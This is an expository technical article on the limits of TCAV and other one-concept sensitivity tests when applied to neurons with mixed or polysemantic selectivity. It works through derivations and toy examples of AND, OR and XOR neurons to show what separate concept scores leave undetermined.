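# Limits of one-concept sensitivity tests such as TCAV for neurons with mixed selectivity

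## What a concept test asks, and what it means for a neuron to have mixed selectivity

Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) measures how strongly a neural network's output responds to a concept that a person has chosen. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced it for image classifiers in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, where their running example is how much stripes matter to the label "zebra". TCAV is a one-concept test, which scores some part of a network against a single concept without taking other concepts into account. Many neurons respond to several concepts, sometimes to unrelated ones and sometimes only to a particular combination. It is unclear how much a list of single-concept scores reveals about these neurons.

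### Neurons, layers and concepts

An image classifier passes pixel values through a series of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers from the previous layer's list, usually by taking weighted sums and then applying a simple nonlinear function such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. These numbers are the layer's activations, and a neuron (or unit) is one entry in the list. In a convolutional network, the kind used in most of the vision examples below, a unit is a channel. The network applies the same weights at every position in the image, so a channel produces one number per position.

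A layer with *m* neurons turns each image into a point in an *m*-dimensional space. Moving in a given direction in that space changes the neurons' activations in fixed proportions, and a single neuron's axis is one direction among many.

In concept testing, a concept is a property that people can name or show by examples. Kim and colleagues define "striped" by a set of striped pictures, and in some experiments they used only 30 images from a search engine. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, uses the word more broadly, for any reusable unit of information that appears across contexts, whether or not people have a description for it. A neuron may respond to a concept in this broader sense that nobody has thought to collect pictures of, and no test against a prepared concept will find it.

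Some neurons fit a single concept well. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied the vision network InceptionV1 neuron by neuron and found a unit that responds to dog heads in any pose. To check this, they used feature visualization, which adjusts an artificial image until the neuron fires as strongly as possible, and it produced dog-like parts. The photographs that activated the neuron most also showed dogs. For such a unit, it makes sense to ask whether it responds to dogs, and the answer is informative.

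### Polysemantic neurons

Another InceptionV1 neuron, 4e:55, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Its visualizations show eyes and whiskers, furry legs, and shiny car fronts as separate things, so Olah and colleagues reject the idea that it responds to some subtle property that cats and cars share. A neuron that responds to several seemingly unrelated concepts is called polysemantic.

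Similar cases are easy to find. Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, show an InceptionV1 neuron that responds to both dog noses and metal poles, and a neuron in the language model GPT2-Medium that responds to commas in lists and to adjectives such as "small" and "tired". Lawrence Chan's essay *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* cites an attempt to have GPT-4 write short explanations for about 307,000 neurons of GPT-2. The explanations captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 of them, under 2 percent. This is a rough upper bound on the share of neurons with one clear meaning, but the rest aren't necessarily polysemantic, since a neuron can also be hard to explain because its activations follow no recognizable pattern.

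Polysemantic neurons make it hard to work out a network's computation from its connections. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 possible connections.

The weak point in this definition is the word "unrelated". Researchers usually find polysemantic neurons by looking at the top activations, the small share of inputs on which a neuron responds most strongly, and noticing distinct groups. Whether groups count as distinct depends on how the inputs are labeled. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that, in language models, inputs that appear to represent several concepts may share a word form. For example, a neuron that responds to "bank" in both the financial and the river sense looks polysemantic to someone who labels by meaning, even though it is responding to one word. Barez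 and colleagues' definition requires that the activations be large for two distinct concepts and that intervening on them change the model's behavior in ways associated with both. Looking at top activations cannot establish the second requirement.

### Pure, linear and nonlinear selectivity

The term "mixed selectivity" comes from neuroscience. According to *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches*, researchers coined it for neurons in the prefrontal cortex that encode a combination of variables during a complex task, such as which picture an animal sees and what it has to do with the picture. *Using fMRI to examine nonlinear mixed selectivity tuning to task and category* gives the standard division. A neuron has pure selectivity if it responds to one variable, linear mixed selectivity if it responds to several and their effects add up, and nonlinear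 mixed selectivity if the response to a combination is not the sum of the responses to its parts.

The table illustrates this division with invented activations for four neurons. Each of two concepts, "striped" and "dog", is either present in a picture or absent.

| Neuron | Neither | Striped only | Dog only | Striped dog | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | pure |
| B | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | linear mixed |
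| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | nonlinear mixed |
| D | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | nonlinear mixed |

The interaction is the response to both concepts together minus the sum of their separate effects. With a baseline of zero, it equals the striped-dog activation minus the two single-concept activations, which is 0 for A and B, 4 for C, and −4 for D.

Neuron C fires only for a conjunction of concepts. The fMRI paper gives the example of the "Jennifer Aniston" neuron in the human hippocampus, which it describes as responding to "female", "actress" and "blonde-haired" together but to none of these alone. Neuron D fires for either concept but not for both, which is the logical function XOR. Brains seem to use such cells. In the navigation task of *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons*, the direction of the reward depended on the XOR of two cues. A linear decoder, which takes a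 weighted sum of the cells' activity, can recover that direction from cells that carry the XOR but not from cells that carry one cue each.

Results like these explain why neuroscientists tend to regard mixing as beneficial. In *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation*, Johnston, Palmer and Freedman (2020) argue that it may help the brain transmit information reliably with unreliable neurons. They add that the mixing observed in sensory, decision-making and motor areas is almost always nonlinear to some degree. Purely additive mixing seems rare enough in brain recordings that some neuroscientists use "mixed selectivity" for the nonlinear kind alone, as *New insights on single-neuron selectivity* does. The brain data do not settle whether additive mixing is equally rare in artificial networks.

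### Why the two terms are not synonyms

Many writers on artificial networks treat polysemanticity and mixed selectivity as the same thing. Black and colleagues do so in a footnote, and He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), who compare methods across neuroscience and artificial network research, call mixed selectivity "a similar notion". They also note that neuroscientists value the flexible, high-dimensional codes that nonlinear mixing makes possible, while people trying to interpret artificial networks see mixing as an obstacle.

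A neuron can depend on a combination of variables without being polysemantic, so mixed selectivity and polysemanticity should be kept as separate terms. The Jennifer Aniston neuron is a clear case of nonlinear mixed selectivity if one describes the input by hair color, sex and profession, but it has a single meaning because it responds to one particular person. He and colleagues use such "grandmother neurons" as the opposite of a polysemantic neuron. The dog-head detector in InceptionV1 also has a single meaning, though the network assembles it from eyes, snout, fur and tongue.

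Conversely, calling a neuron polysemantic doesn't specify how its concepts combine. If the presence of each concept counts as a variable, neuron 4e:55 has mixed selectivity, but the description above doesn't show whether the mixing is linear. Testing this would require images with a cat's face and the front of a car in the same region, and few photographs are like that. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, point out that the neuroscientists' models give every task variable a value on every trial, whereas models of polysemantic neurons usually assume that most features are absent from most inputs. Researchers who rely on existing photographs are limited to the combinations those photographs contain, while an experimenter who designs a task can present every combination.

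### Why such neurons arise

The leading explanation of polysemantic neurons is superposition, the storing of more features than a layer has dimensions. A feature here is roughly a property of the input that the network represents. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, start from the idea that each feature has a direction in activation space and that a layer's activations are the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by its strength. A space of *m* dimensions can hold only *m* directions at right angles to one another, so any further feature must overlap with others. When one feature is present, the features it overlaps with then appear faintly present too. This interference is tolerable if features are sparse, meaning that each is present in few inputs, because overlapping features then seldom occur together.

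The smallest case has two features and one dimension. Let *f*₁ and *f*₂ each be 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, independently, and store them as *h* = *f*₁ − *f*₂. The first feature is present if *h* is positive, and the second is present if *h* is negative. The scheme fails only when both are present and cancel out, which has probability *p*². Shi and colleagues calculate that a ReLU readout recovers a share 1 − *p*/(1 − *p*) of each feature's variance, or about 89 percent at *p* = 0.1.

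Small networks can learn to store more features than they have dimensions. Elhage and colleagues trained a network to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network kept only the two most important. At 80 percent sparsity it stored four features in opposite pairs, and at 90 percent it stored all five as a pentagon. With five directions and two neurons, at least one neuron has to help represent several features.

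So superposition produces polysemantic neurons, but the reverse inference fails, and a simple rotation is enough to show it. Let one neuron carry *f*₁ and another *f*₂, with no overlap at all. Now turn the two feature directions by 45 degrees, so that the neurons carry

*n*₁ = (*f*₁ − *f*₂)/√2 and *n*₂ = (*f*₁ + *f*₂)/√2.

Each neuron now depends on both features, and if the features are unrelated, each neuron is polysemantic. The feature directions are still at right angles, however, and both features can be recovered exactly as *f*₁ = (*n*₁ + *n*₂)/√2 and *f*₂ = (*n*₂ − *n*₁)/√2. With two features in two dimensions, there is no superposition. Both neurons have linear mixed selectivity, like neuron B in the table.

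The ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which encourages features to line up with individual neurons rather than mix, but Elhage and colleagues stress that this does not guarantee they will. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al., 2024) shows that polysemantic neurons can arise incidentally even when there are ample neurons for all the features. Chan's essay describes a case in which mixing is the sensible way to compute. To multiply two numbers, a small network can use the identity *xy* = ((*x* + *y*)² − (*x* − *y*)²)/4, with neurons that respond to the sum or the difference. Someone testing those neurons for *x* and for *y* would find that they respond to both, and might wonder what the two have in common.

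According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a real trained network comes from each source. Chan suspects that superposition accounts for a substantial part. The proportions matter for undoing the mixing, because a change of coordinates recovers rotated features, as it just did for *f*₁ and *f*₂, but no rotation can separate features in superposition.

### The claim about concept tests

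Gupta and Kumar (2025) criticize TCAV in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*. They grant that TCAV and related methods are powerful for testing hypotheses, but object that these methods "fundamentally treat a neuron's response monolithically", assessing sensitivity to one concept at a time "rather than decomposing its function into multiple constituent concepts". They make a similar complaint about Network Dissection, which labels a unit with the concept whose location in images best matches where the unit fires.

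The wording describes TCAV inaccurately, because Kim and colleagues test a class output, such as the network's score for "zebra", rather than individual neurons. Their result is the fraction of zebra images for which moving a layer's activations slightly in the "striped" direction raises that score. Individual neurons enter only as coordinates of that layer. The paper briefly mentions testing against an "output class or state value", which suggests other targets, but its definitions and formula are about classes. Even the question about stripes and zebras that Gupta and Kumar quote to illustrate TCAV concerns a class. The complaint fits Network Dissection better, since that method examines single units.

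TCAV and Network Dissection can test more than one concept, but they don't provide a rule for combining the results. A researcher can run TCAV a second time for "dog" and a third time for "grass", and Network Dissection compares each unit with a large dictionary of concepts.

More exactly, then, testing concepts one at a time does not decompose a neuron's function, however many concepts are tested and even if the target is the neuron itself. A decomposition would include which concepts affect the neuron, how much each contributes and how the contributions combine, so that someone who knew which concepts were present in a new image could predict the activation. Gupta and Kumar's own remedy, an index of whether a neuron's top activations fall into distinct clusters, provides less than this because it is mainly a way of finding the concepts.

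Testing concepts one at a time cannot distinguish neurons B and D in the table. Both have an activation of 2 for stripes alone and for a dog alone, but for a striped dog, B has an activation of 4 and D has an activation of 0. The same procedure is enough for neuron A, because once a researcher has ruled out other concepts, its response to stripes describes it completely.

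## How TCAV computes a concept score, and what happens when the target is a neuron

TCAV gives each pair of a concept and a class a score between 0 and 1. The score depends on a derivative through the network's later layers, and that derivative behaves differently when the target is a neuron instead of a class.

### From example pictures to a score

An analyst who wants to test stripes collects a set of pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, runs both through the network and records the activations at one chosen layer. The analyst then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The classifier multiplies each neuron's activation by a weight, adds up the results and labels the picture striped if the total exceeds a threshold. The boundary between the two labels is flat, and the concept activation vector (CAV) is the direction perpendicular to it that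 points to the striped side. Kim and colleagues scale the CAV to length one, so its coordinate for each neuron is the classifier's weight on that neuron divided by the length of the weight vector.

Write **a**(*x*) for the activations that picture *x* produces in this layer, *h*(**a**) for the class score that the rest of the network computes from them, and **v** for the CAV. The conceptual sensitivity is the rate at which the class score changes as the activations move along the CAV:

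*S*(*x*) = lim (ε → 0) [*h*(**a**(*x*) + ε**v**) − *h*(**a**(*x*))] / ε = ∇*h*(**a**(*x*)) · **v**

The gradient ∇*h* lists how fast the class score changes with each activation. In a layer of two neurons with gradient (3, −1) and CAV (0.8, 0.6), the sensitivity is 3 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.6 = 1.8, so a small step toward "striped" raises the zebra score. The TCAV score is the fraction of the class's pictures, *X*, on which this happens:

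TCAV = |{*x* in *X* : *S*(*x*) > 0}| / |*X*|

A score of 0.9 therefore doesn't mean that stripes account for 90 percent of the zebra score.

Any set of pictures, even a random one, yields a CAV. To screen out meaningless CAVs, Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure with new random pictures, typically 500 times. They then use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5, the score that indicates no consistent influence, and drop concepts that fail the test.

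### Tests on image classes

Among the CAVs that passed the t-test, "striped" was always the most important texture for the zebra class in two widely used image classifiers. "Dotted" also scored high for zebras in one layer, but it failed the t-test. The method also linked red to fire engines and arms to dumbbells. These results agree with common sense, but that is fairly weak support for the method because nobody knows independently what the two networks rely on.

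For a stricter test, Kim and colleagues built a dataset that let them estimate which concept a network relied on. They wrote captions into pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and trained four networks on versions of the dataset that differed in how often the caption was wrong. A network could learn to use the picture, the caption or both. The researchers then measured each network's accuracy on pictures without captions, which should stay high if the network uses the picture. For cabs, the networks relied mainly on the picture at every level of caption noise, and TCAV scored the picture concept higher than the caption concept. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions rose as the captions became less reliable, and so did the TCAV score for the picture concept. The researchers also tested saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect the output. In an experiment with 50 participants,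 people who looked at these maps identified the more important concept only 52 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

The caption experiment is good evidence that TCAV can identify which of two concepts matters more to a class, but it doesn't test whether TCAV can show how the picture and caption jointly affect the prediction.

TCAV's significance test may accept concepts that are irrelevant to a class. In *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021) applied TCAV to pairs that seem unrelated, such as texture for great white sharks and color for aprons. The t-test declared the concept significant in every layer they tried. They replaced it with a permutation test, which shuffles the labels "concept" and "not concept", trains a CAV on each shuffled set and checks how often these meaningless CAVs score as far from neutral as the real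 one. For the shark class, this lowered the false positive rate of TCAV's own sensitivity measure from 100 to 60 percent. They attribute the t-test's errors to scores from meaningless CAVs varying more than the test assumes. However, they counted false positives by guessing which concepts were irrelevant, and a network could well use color to recognize aprons.

Pfau and colleagues also compared sensitivities for individual images with the measured effect of changing those images. They trained a network on images of lymph node tissue in which cancerous samples had higher contrast, changed the contrast of each test image by 3 percent, and recorded how much the output moved. In the layer where TCAV did worst, its derivative was uncorrelated with the true change (Kendall's τ of −0.09), while a variant that takes a step of fixed size along the CAV reached 0.85. The derivative put pairs of images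 in the right order 45 percent of the time in that layer and 68 to 70 percent in three later layers, while the variant managed at least 83 percent in all four. The derivative is therefore a usable but poor guide to the effect of a realistically sized change.

### A neuron in the CAV's own layer

The target in the formula for *S*(*x*) can be any number that the network computes smoothly from the chosen layer, not only a class score. For CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2026) used the similarity between a picture and the phrase "a photo of a zebra". A neuron's activation is also such a number. The claims about neurons that follow, here and for later layers, are derived from TCAV's definitions and are not published results.

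Suppose the target is neuron *j* in the same layer as the CAV. Then *h*(**a**) = *a*ⱼ. Its gradient is 1 in position *j* and 0 everywhere else, whatever the picture, so

*S*(*x*) = *v*ⱼ for every *x*.

The sensitivity is the *j*-th coordinate of the CAV, so the TCAV score is 1 if that coordinate is positive and 0 if it isn't, whichever test pictures are used. A neuron that fires on half of the striped pictures gets the same score as one that fires on all of them, provided the classifier gives both neurons a positive weight.

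Pfau and colleagues note the same effect for classes, where any fixed CAV produces an extreme score if the rest of the network is linear. They use this to explain why scores move away from neutral as the chosen layer gets closer to the output.

Repeating the procedure with new random pictures can produce an average score between 0 and 1. This average is the share of runs in which the classifier gave neuron *j* a positive weight. An average of 0.7 would reflect chance variation in the random pictures, and would not be evidence that the neuron responds to stripes in 70 percent of cases.

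When the target is a neuron in the tested layer, the test also loses what distinguishes TCAV from a simple classifier. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes whether the network encodes a concept, measured by the classifier's accuracy, from whether it uses the concept for a prediction, measured by the sensitivity. This distinction matters because, as *ICON decomposition* (2026) stresses, a classifier can often read a concept from a layer even though the network never relies on it. When the target is a class, the derivative passes through the rest of the network, so it carries information about whether the network uses the concept. No computation lies between a layer and one of its own neurons, so the derivative is only the classifier's weight for that neuron.

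In a convolutional network, a channel has one number per image position, so an analyst must reduce it to a single number before using it as the target. Kim and colleagues flatten the layer into a list, which gives the CAV a separate coordinate for every channel at every position. If the analyst uses the channel's average over positions, the sensitivity is the average of the channel's CAV coordinates, and the score is again 0 or 1. If the analyst uses the channel's maximum, the sensitivity is the channel's CAV coordinate at the position where it peaks, and the score is the share of pictures whose peak falls on a position with a positive coordinate. That score may depend more on where striped objects appear in the pictures than on the stripes themselves. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) warns that CAVs can depend on position in this way.

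### A neuron in a later layer

If the neuron sits further along the network than the CAV, there is some computation to differentiate through. The simplest case is a ReLU neuron in the next layer, with activation

*n* = max(0, **w** · **a** + *b*).

When the neuron is active, its gradient is **w**, so the sensitivity is **w** · **v**. When it is inactive, both are zero. TCAV counts only positive sensitivities, so the score is the share of test pictures that activate the neuron if **w** · **v** is positive, and 0 otherwise.

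That share depends on the choice of pictures. A neuron with **w** · **v** = 0.5 that fires on 50 of 1,000 random photographs has a TCAV score of 0.05 for "striped" on that set, which a reader used to class scores would take for a strong negative influence. For the same neuron and concept, the score is 1 on the pictures that activate the neuron most, because it fires on all of them.

With more layers between the concept's layer and the neuron, the gradient can take many values, because different pictures activate different neurons along the way. The score is then more informative, but it also depends more on the mix of pictures. Suppose a small step toward "whiskers" in an early layer raises the activation of 4e:55, the cat-and-car neuron, on pictures of cats but not on pictures of cars. A test set of 60 cats and 40 cars gives a score of 0.6, and one of 20 cats and 80 cars gives 0.2. A class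 can be tested on its own pictures, but a neuron has no such set, so the analyst has to choose one. The neuron is inactive on most random photographs. If the analyst instead uses the pictures that activate it most, the most common concept among them dominates the score.

The fixed-size step in Pfau and colleagues' variant would help with silent neurons, because it can move the activations past a neuron's threshold, which a derivative cannot do. It would not settle which pictures to use.

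### Published work on single neurons

No published study seems to use a single neuron as TCAV's target. The closest is *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* (Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis, 2024), which measures how a concept in one layer contributes to a concept in a later layer. It finds both concepts automatically, by clustering image regions according to their activations. The later concept is the center of a cluster, **q**, in the later layer's activation space. The target is the closeness of the later layer's activations to **q**, and the sensitivity is positive if a step along the earlier concept's CAV brings them closer. (The printed formula takes the gradient of the distance, which has the opposite sign.) The score is again the fraction of sensitivities that are positive.

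Kowal and colleagues solve the problem of choosing inputs by using the image regions in the later concept's cluster. In a network that recognizes tow trucks, for example, they find that a concept they describe as "wheel on the road" draws on two earlier concepts, wheels and asphalt. They score each link separately, so the scores don't show whether the later concept needs both earlier ones or whether either is enough.

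Researchers who study language models use CAV-like coordinates to analyze single neurons, a method they call probing. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (2021), a survey, describes the usual method as training a linear classifier to detect a concept and treating its weight on each neuron as that neuron's importance for the concept. *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (2023) describes ranking neurons by the absolute value of this weight. Such a ranking ignores the weight's sign, whereas a TCAV score for a neuron in the same layer would depend only on the sign.

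Such rankings can also hide which concept a neuron matters for. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (2021) modifies an earlier ranking that gave every label an equal number of places, even if ten neurons mattered for one label and only two for another. The new version ranks neurons by their average absolute weight over all labels. This worked better in early experiments, but a neuron with moderate weights for several labels can now rank the same as one with a large weight for a single label.

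For images, *HINT* (2022) links individual neurons to concepts and identifies "multimodal neurons" that are relevant to several. These links help show that a neuron has mixed selectivity, but they do not describe how it combines the concepts.

### What counting signs discards

Sensitivities of 0.001 and 10 add the same amount to a TCAV score. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a measure could account for the size of the sensitivity, and others have used such measures. *CEBaB* (2022), a benchmark for explanations of language models, uses the sensitivity itself. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) averages the sensitivities over the pictures of a class.

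Averaging doesn't fully solve the problem for neurons. For the next-layer ReLU neuron above, the average is **w** · **v** multiplied by the share of pictures on which the neuron fires. A neuron with a sensitivity of 0.5 on 5 percent of the pictures and zero on the rest therefore has the same average, 0.025, as a neuron with a sensitivity of 0.025 on all of them.

Sign counting also makes scores unstable, because a sensitivity near zero can change sign when the CAV changes slightly. To measure how much results vary with the choice of random examples, Wenkmann and Garreau trained 50 CAVs at each of several values of *N*, the number of random examples, from 10 to 300. They repeated this ten times on images, tables, text and combined image-text models. The variance of the CAVs and of an input's sensitivity fell roughly in proportion to 1/*N*, but in most settings the variance of the TCAV score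 stopped falling. They attribute this to "borderline points", inputs whose sensitivity is at or near zero.

Schnoor and colleagues give a simple model of the effect. For one picture, let μ be the true sensitivity and let the estimate vary around it with variance σ²/*N*. The estimate is then positive with probability

Φ(√*N* μ/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If μ is zero, the probability is one half for every *N*. The estimate gets ever closer to zero, but its sign remains a coin flip. If μ is small but not zero, more data does help eventually. With μ/σ = 0.05, the probability of a positive sign is about 0.69 at *N* = 100, 0.94 at *N* = 1,000 and almost 1 at *N* = 10,000. So the instability is permanent only for exactly neutral concepts, but for nearly neutral ones it can outlast any realistic budget.

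TCAV scores are least stable for neurons in the CAV's own layer. When the target is a class, some pictures usually have clearly positive or negative sensitivities, and these keep their signs from run to run. For a neuron in the CAV's layer, every picture has the same sensitivity, the CAV's coordinate *v*ⱼ for that neuron, so all the signs flip together. If the true coordinate is zero, the score jumps between 0 and 1, which gives it the largest variance possible for a number in that range.

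Schnoor and colleagues' remedy, α-TCAV, replaces the yes-or-no count with the smooth function Φ(α*S*). Large positive sensitivities still count as nearly 1 and large negative ones as nearly 0, but a sensitivity of zero counts as one half. The parameter α sets how sharp the transition is: as α grows, the score approaches ordinary TCAV, and as it shrinks, every picture's value approaches one half. With α = √*N*/σ, a picture's value is the probability that its true sensitivity is positive, given the estimate and no prior preference for either sign. To score a whole class, Schnoor and colleagues divide each picture's sensitivity by its own standard error, apply Φ, and average the results.

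Applied to a neuron in the CAV's own layer, this calibrated version becomes Φ(*v*ⱼ / standard error of *v*ⱼ), the probability that the classifier's weight on the neuron is truly positive. A silent neuron in the next layer has a gradient of zero, so it gets the neutral value of one half instead of counting against the concept. Both scores improve on a bare 0 or 1, but they measure confidence in the sign of an effect, not its strength. With enough data, even a tiny positive weight will score close to 1.

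Wenkmann and Garreau disagree with Schnoor and colleagues about how to use a fixed supply of random pictures. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend splitting the pictures over several runs and averaging the TCAV scores, since the variance then falls with the number of runs. Schnoor and colleagues object that splitting makes each CAV noisier and pulls the average toward one half. They prefer to train one CAV on all the pictures and use the smooth score, which under their model can match the expected value of the averaged score with no more variance. The disagreement is limited because Wenkmann and Garreau's advice is for people who keep the ordinary sign count. For people who care mainly about the CAV itself, they also recommend using as many pictures per run as possible.

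### Why a classifier's weight on a neuron can mislead

A stable weight can still give the wrong answer about a neuron. Suppose a layer has two neurons. The first carries the concept *c*, which is 1 in striped pictures and 0 in others, plus an unrelated signal *d*, such as brightness. The second carries only *d*:

*n*₁ = *c* + *d*, *n*₂ = *d*.

To detect stripes, a classifier should compute *n*₁ − *n*₂, which equals *c* exactly. The second neuron behaves identically whether or not stripes are present, but it gets a weight of −1 because subtracting it cancels the brightness in the first neuron. A TCAV test of the second neuron would give a score of 0, the same as for a neuron that stripes suppress. Collecting more pictures would make this wrong score more consistent without correcting it.

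This problem is also known in brain imaging. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, by Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, examined when a model's weights permit conclusions about the brain. Following their work, researchers call the classifier's weights a filter and distinguish this from a pattern, which describes how the concept shows up in each measurement. *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* converts a filter **w** to a pattern **p** using **p** = Σ**w** (in slightly different notation), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the measurements. In the example, the filter (1, −1) becomes a pattern proportional to (1, 0), which correctly assigns the concept to the first neuron alone.

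Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) applied this distinction to CAVs in *Navigating Neural Space*. Their pattern CAV is the average activation vector of the concept pictures minus that of the other pictures. In one test, they used a two-dimensional model built to ignore the concept, so its sensitivity should be zero. The sensitivity measured with an ordinary CAV changed with the direction of an unrelated signal in the data, while the sensitivity measured with the pattern CAV stayed at zero.

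In trained networks, Pahde and colleagues inserted concepts into images, such as a timestamp on photographs of skin lesions, and compared each CAV with the true change in activations. The pattern CAV was closer to the direction of the true change in all 13 convolutional layers of the image classifier VGG16, on all three of their controlled datasets. The neurons with the largest coordinates in the pattern CAV responded to the timestamp, while several of the ordinary CAV's top neurons responded to other things.

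A further experiment used synthetic birds from ten classes, each defined by a single body part such as the wings, with all other parts random. A network must use the defining part to classify these birds well, so its TCAV score for that part should be far from 0.5. The pattern CAV gave the maximum distance from 0.5 for all three networks, while ordinary CAVs did so for only one. However, this distance does not show the direction of the effect, so a network would also reach the maximum if the defining part seemed to count against the class.

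Ordinary CAVs remained better at separating concept pictures from other pictures, which is what the classifier learns to do. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) distinguishes probing, which predicts a concept from the neurons, from explaining a neuron, which means predicting its activation from concepts. The pattern CAV predicts activations from concepts, one neuron and one concept at a time.

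Weights can also miss neurons that carry the concept. If two neurons respond to stripes, a classifier may need only one of them. This is especially likely with L1 regularization, which penalizes the total size of the weights. According to *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, this penalty pushes most weights to zero. A neuron whose activations are a thousand times larger than another's also needs only a thousandth of the weight for the same effect, so a ranking by weight can place it near the bottom.

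For a single neuron, the pattern CAV's coordinate is the neuron's average activation on striped pictures minus its average on the others. *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (2024) uses a similar method to rank neurons without training a classifier. The difference in averages is easier to interpret than a classifier's weight, and computing it requires no derivative or concept vector. But because it averages over everything else in the pictures, a neuron that responds weakly to all stripes can have the same coordinate as one that responds strongly to stripes only when a dog is present.

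## What separate concept scores leave undetermined, and the two-factor test that recovers it

Neurons that combine concepts in different ways can also have the same average sensitivities and TCAV scores. A small example with exact numbers shows which neurons these measures fail to distinguish and what further measurement would distinguish them.

### Four neurons and two concepts

Let *a* be the strength of "striped" in a picture and *b* the strength of "dog". Suppose that both range evenly from 0 to 1 and vary independently, and that a layer represents them along two directions at right angles. Suppose also that the CAVs match these directions exactly, so that estimation errors play no part. Four neurons further along the network combine the two strengths in different ways:

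- The sum neuron computes *a* + *b*.
- The AND neuron computes 2 max(0, *a* + *b* − 1). It stays silent until the total strength passes 1.
- The OR neuron computes 2 min(1, *a* + *b*). It climbs until the total reaches 1 and then stays at 2.
- The XOR neuron computes 2 min(*a* + *b*, 2 − *a* − *b*). It climbs in the same way but then falls back to 0.

The last label is slightly imprecise because the neuron responds fully to either concept alone, as XOR requires, but also to a half-strength mixture of both.

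The sensitivity to stripes is the slope of the neuron's activation as *a* increases. For the sum neuron it is 1 in every picture. For the other three it depends on whether *a* + *b* exceeds 1, which happens in exactly half of the pictures. The AND neuron has a sensitivity of 0 when the sum is below 1 and 2 when it is above, the OR neuron has 2 below and 0 above, and the XOR neuron has 2 below and −2 above. The formulas are symmetric in *a* and *b*, so the values for "dog" are the same. The table gives the average sensitivity and the TCAV score (the share of pictures with positive sensitivity) for either concept.

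| Neuron | Average sensitivity, all pictures | TCAV score, all pictures | TCAV score, top 10% of activations | TCAV score, pictures with *a* + *b* < 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| AND | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| XOR | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Over all pictures, three of the four neurons have a TCAV score of 0.5 for both concepts. TCAV's significance test treats 0.5 as no effect, so a researcher would conclude that neither stripes nor dogs affect these neurons, although nothing else does. The average sensitivity avoids this mistake for the AND and OR neurons, but it gives them the same value as the sum neuron.

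No other summary of the sensitivities would separate AND from OR. For both neurons, half of the pictures have a sensitivity of 2 to each concept and the other half have 0, so the two lists have the same median, variance and histogram. They differ only in which pictures have which value.

Kim and colleagues describe a two-concept version of TCAV. An analyst trains the classifier to separate, say, striped pictures from dotted ones, and the resulting "relative CAV" points from one concept toward the other. This helps in comparing similar concepts, but it measures which concept matters more, not how the two combine. In the example, a step from "dog" toward "striped" raises the "striped" strength and lowers the "dog" strength by the same amount. The effects cancel, so the relative sensitivity is zero for all four neurons.

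An analyst could also make a partial dependence plot, which shows the neuron's activation against the strength of stripes, averaged over dogs at each point. The AND neuron gives the curve *a*², which bends upward, and the OR neuron gives 1 + 2*a* − *a*², which bends downward, so the plot distinguishes them. But a neuron that computes *a*² + *b*² − 1/3, which just adds the two effects, gives the same curves as the AND neuron, *a*² for stripes and *b*² for dogs. More generally, Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013) point out in *Peeking Inside the Black Box* that a partial dependence plot alone can never show that a model is additive.

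### How the choice of pictures changes the scores

Computing the scores from only the pictures that activate each neuron most strongly separates AND from OR. The AND neuron's strongest responses all come from pictures in which *a* + *b* exceeds 1, where its sensitivity is positive, so its score rises from 0.5 to 1. The OR neuron reaches its maximum on half of all pictures, and adding more of either concept to those pictures doesn't change its response, so its score falls to 0. The XOR neuron's strongest responses lie on both sides of the line *a* + *b* = 1, so its score stays at 0.5.

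These new scores are also misleading. The AND neuron now has the same score as the sum neuron. The OR neuron has the same score as a neuron that stripes and dogs suppress, even though the OR neuron fires strongly because one or both are present.

The last column of the table covers pictures with little of either concept, or a lot of one and hardly any of the other. The AND neuron outputs zero on all of them. The OR and XOR neurons both compute 2(*a* + *b*) there, so no measurement on these pictures could tell them apart. Ordinary photographs may be like this for many pairs of concepts, and superposition depends on concepts rarely being strongly present together.

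### The interaction

Now let each concept be either fully present or absent. Write *n*₁₀ for the activation when only the first concept is present, *n*₁₁ for the activation when both are, and so on. Without assuming a baseline of zero, the interaction is

*n*₁₁ − *n*₁₀ − *n*₀₁ + *n*₀₀.

The same expression can be written as (*n*₁₁ − *n*₀₁) − (*n*₁₀ − *n*₀₀), which is the effect of adding stripes when a dog is present minus the effect when there is no dog.

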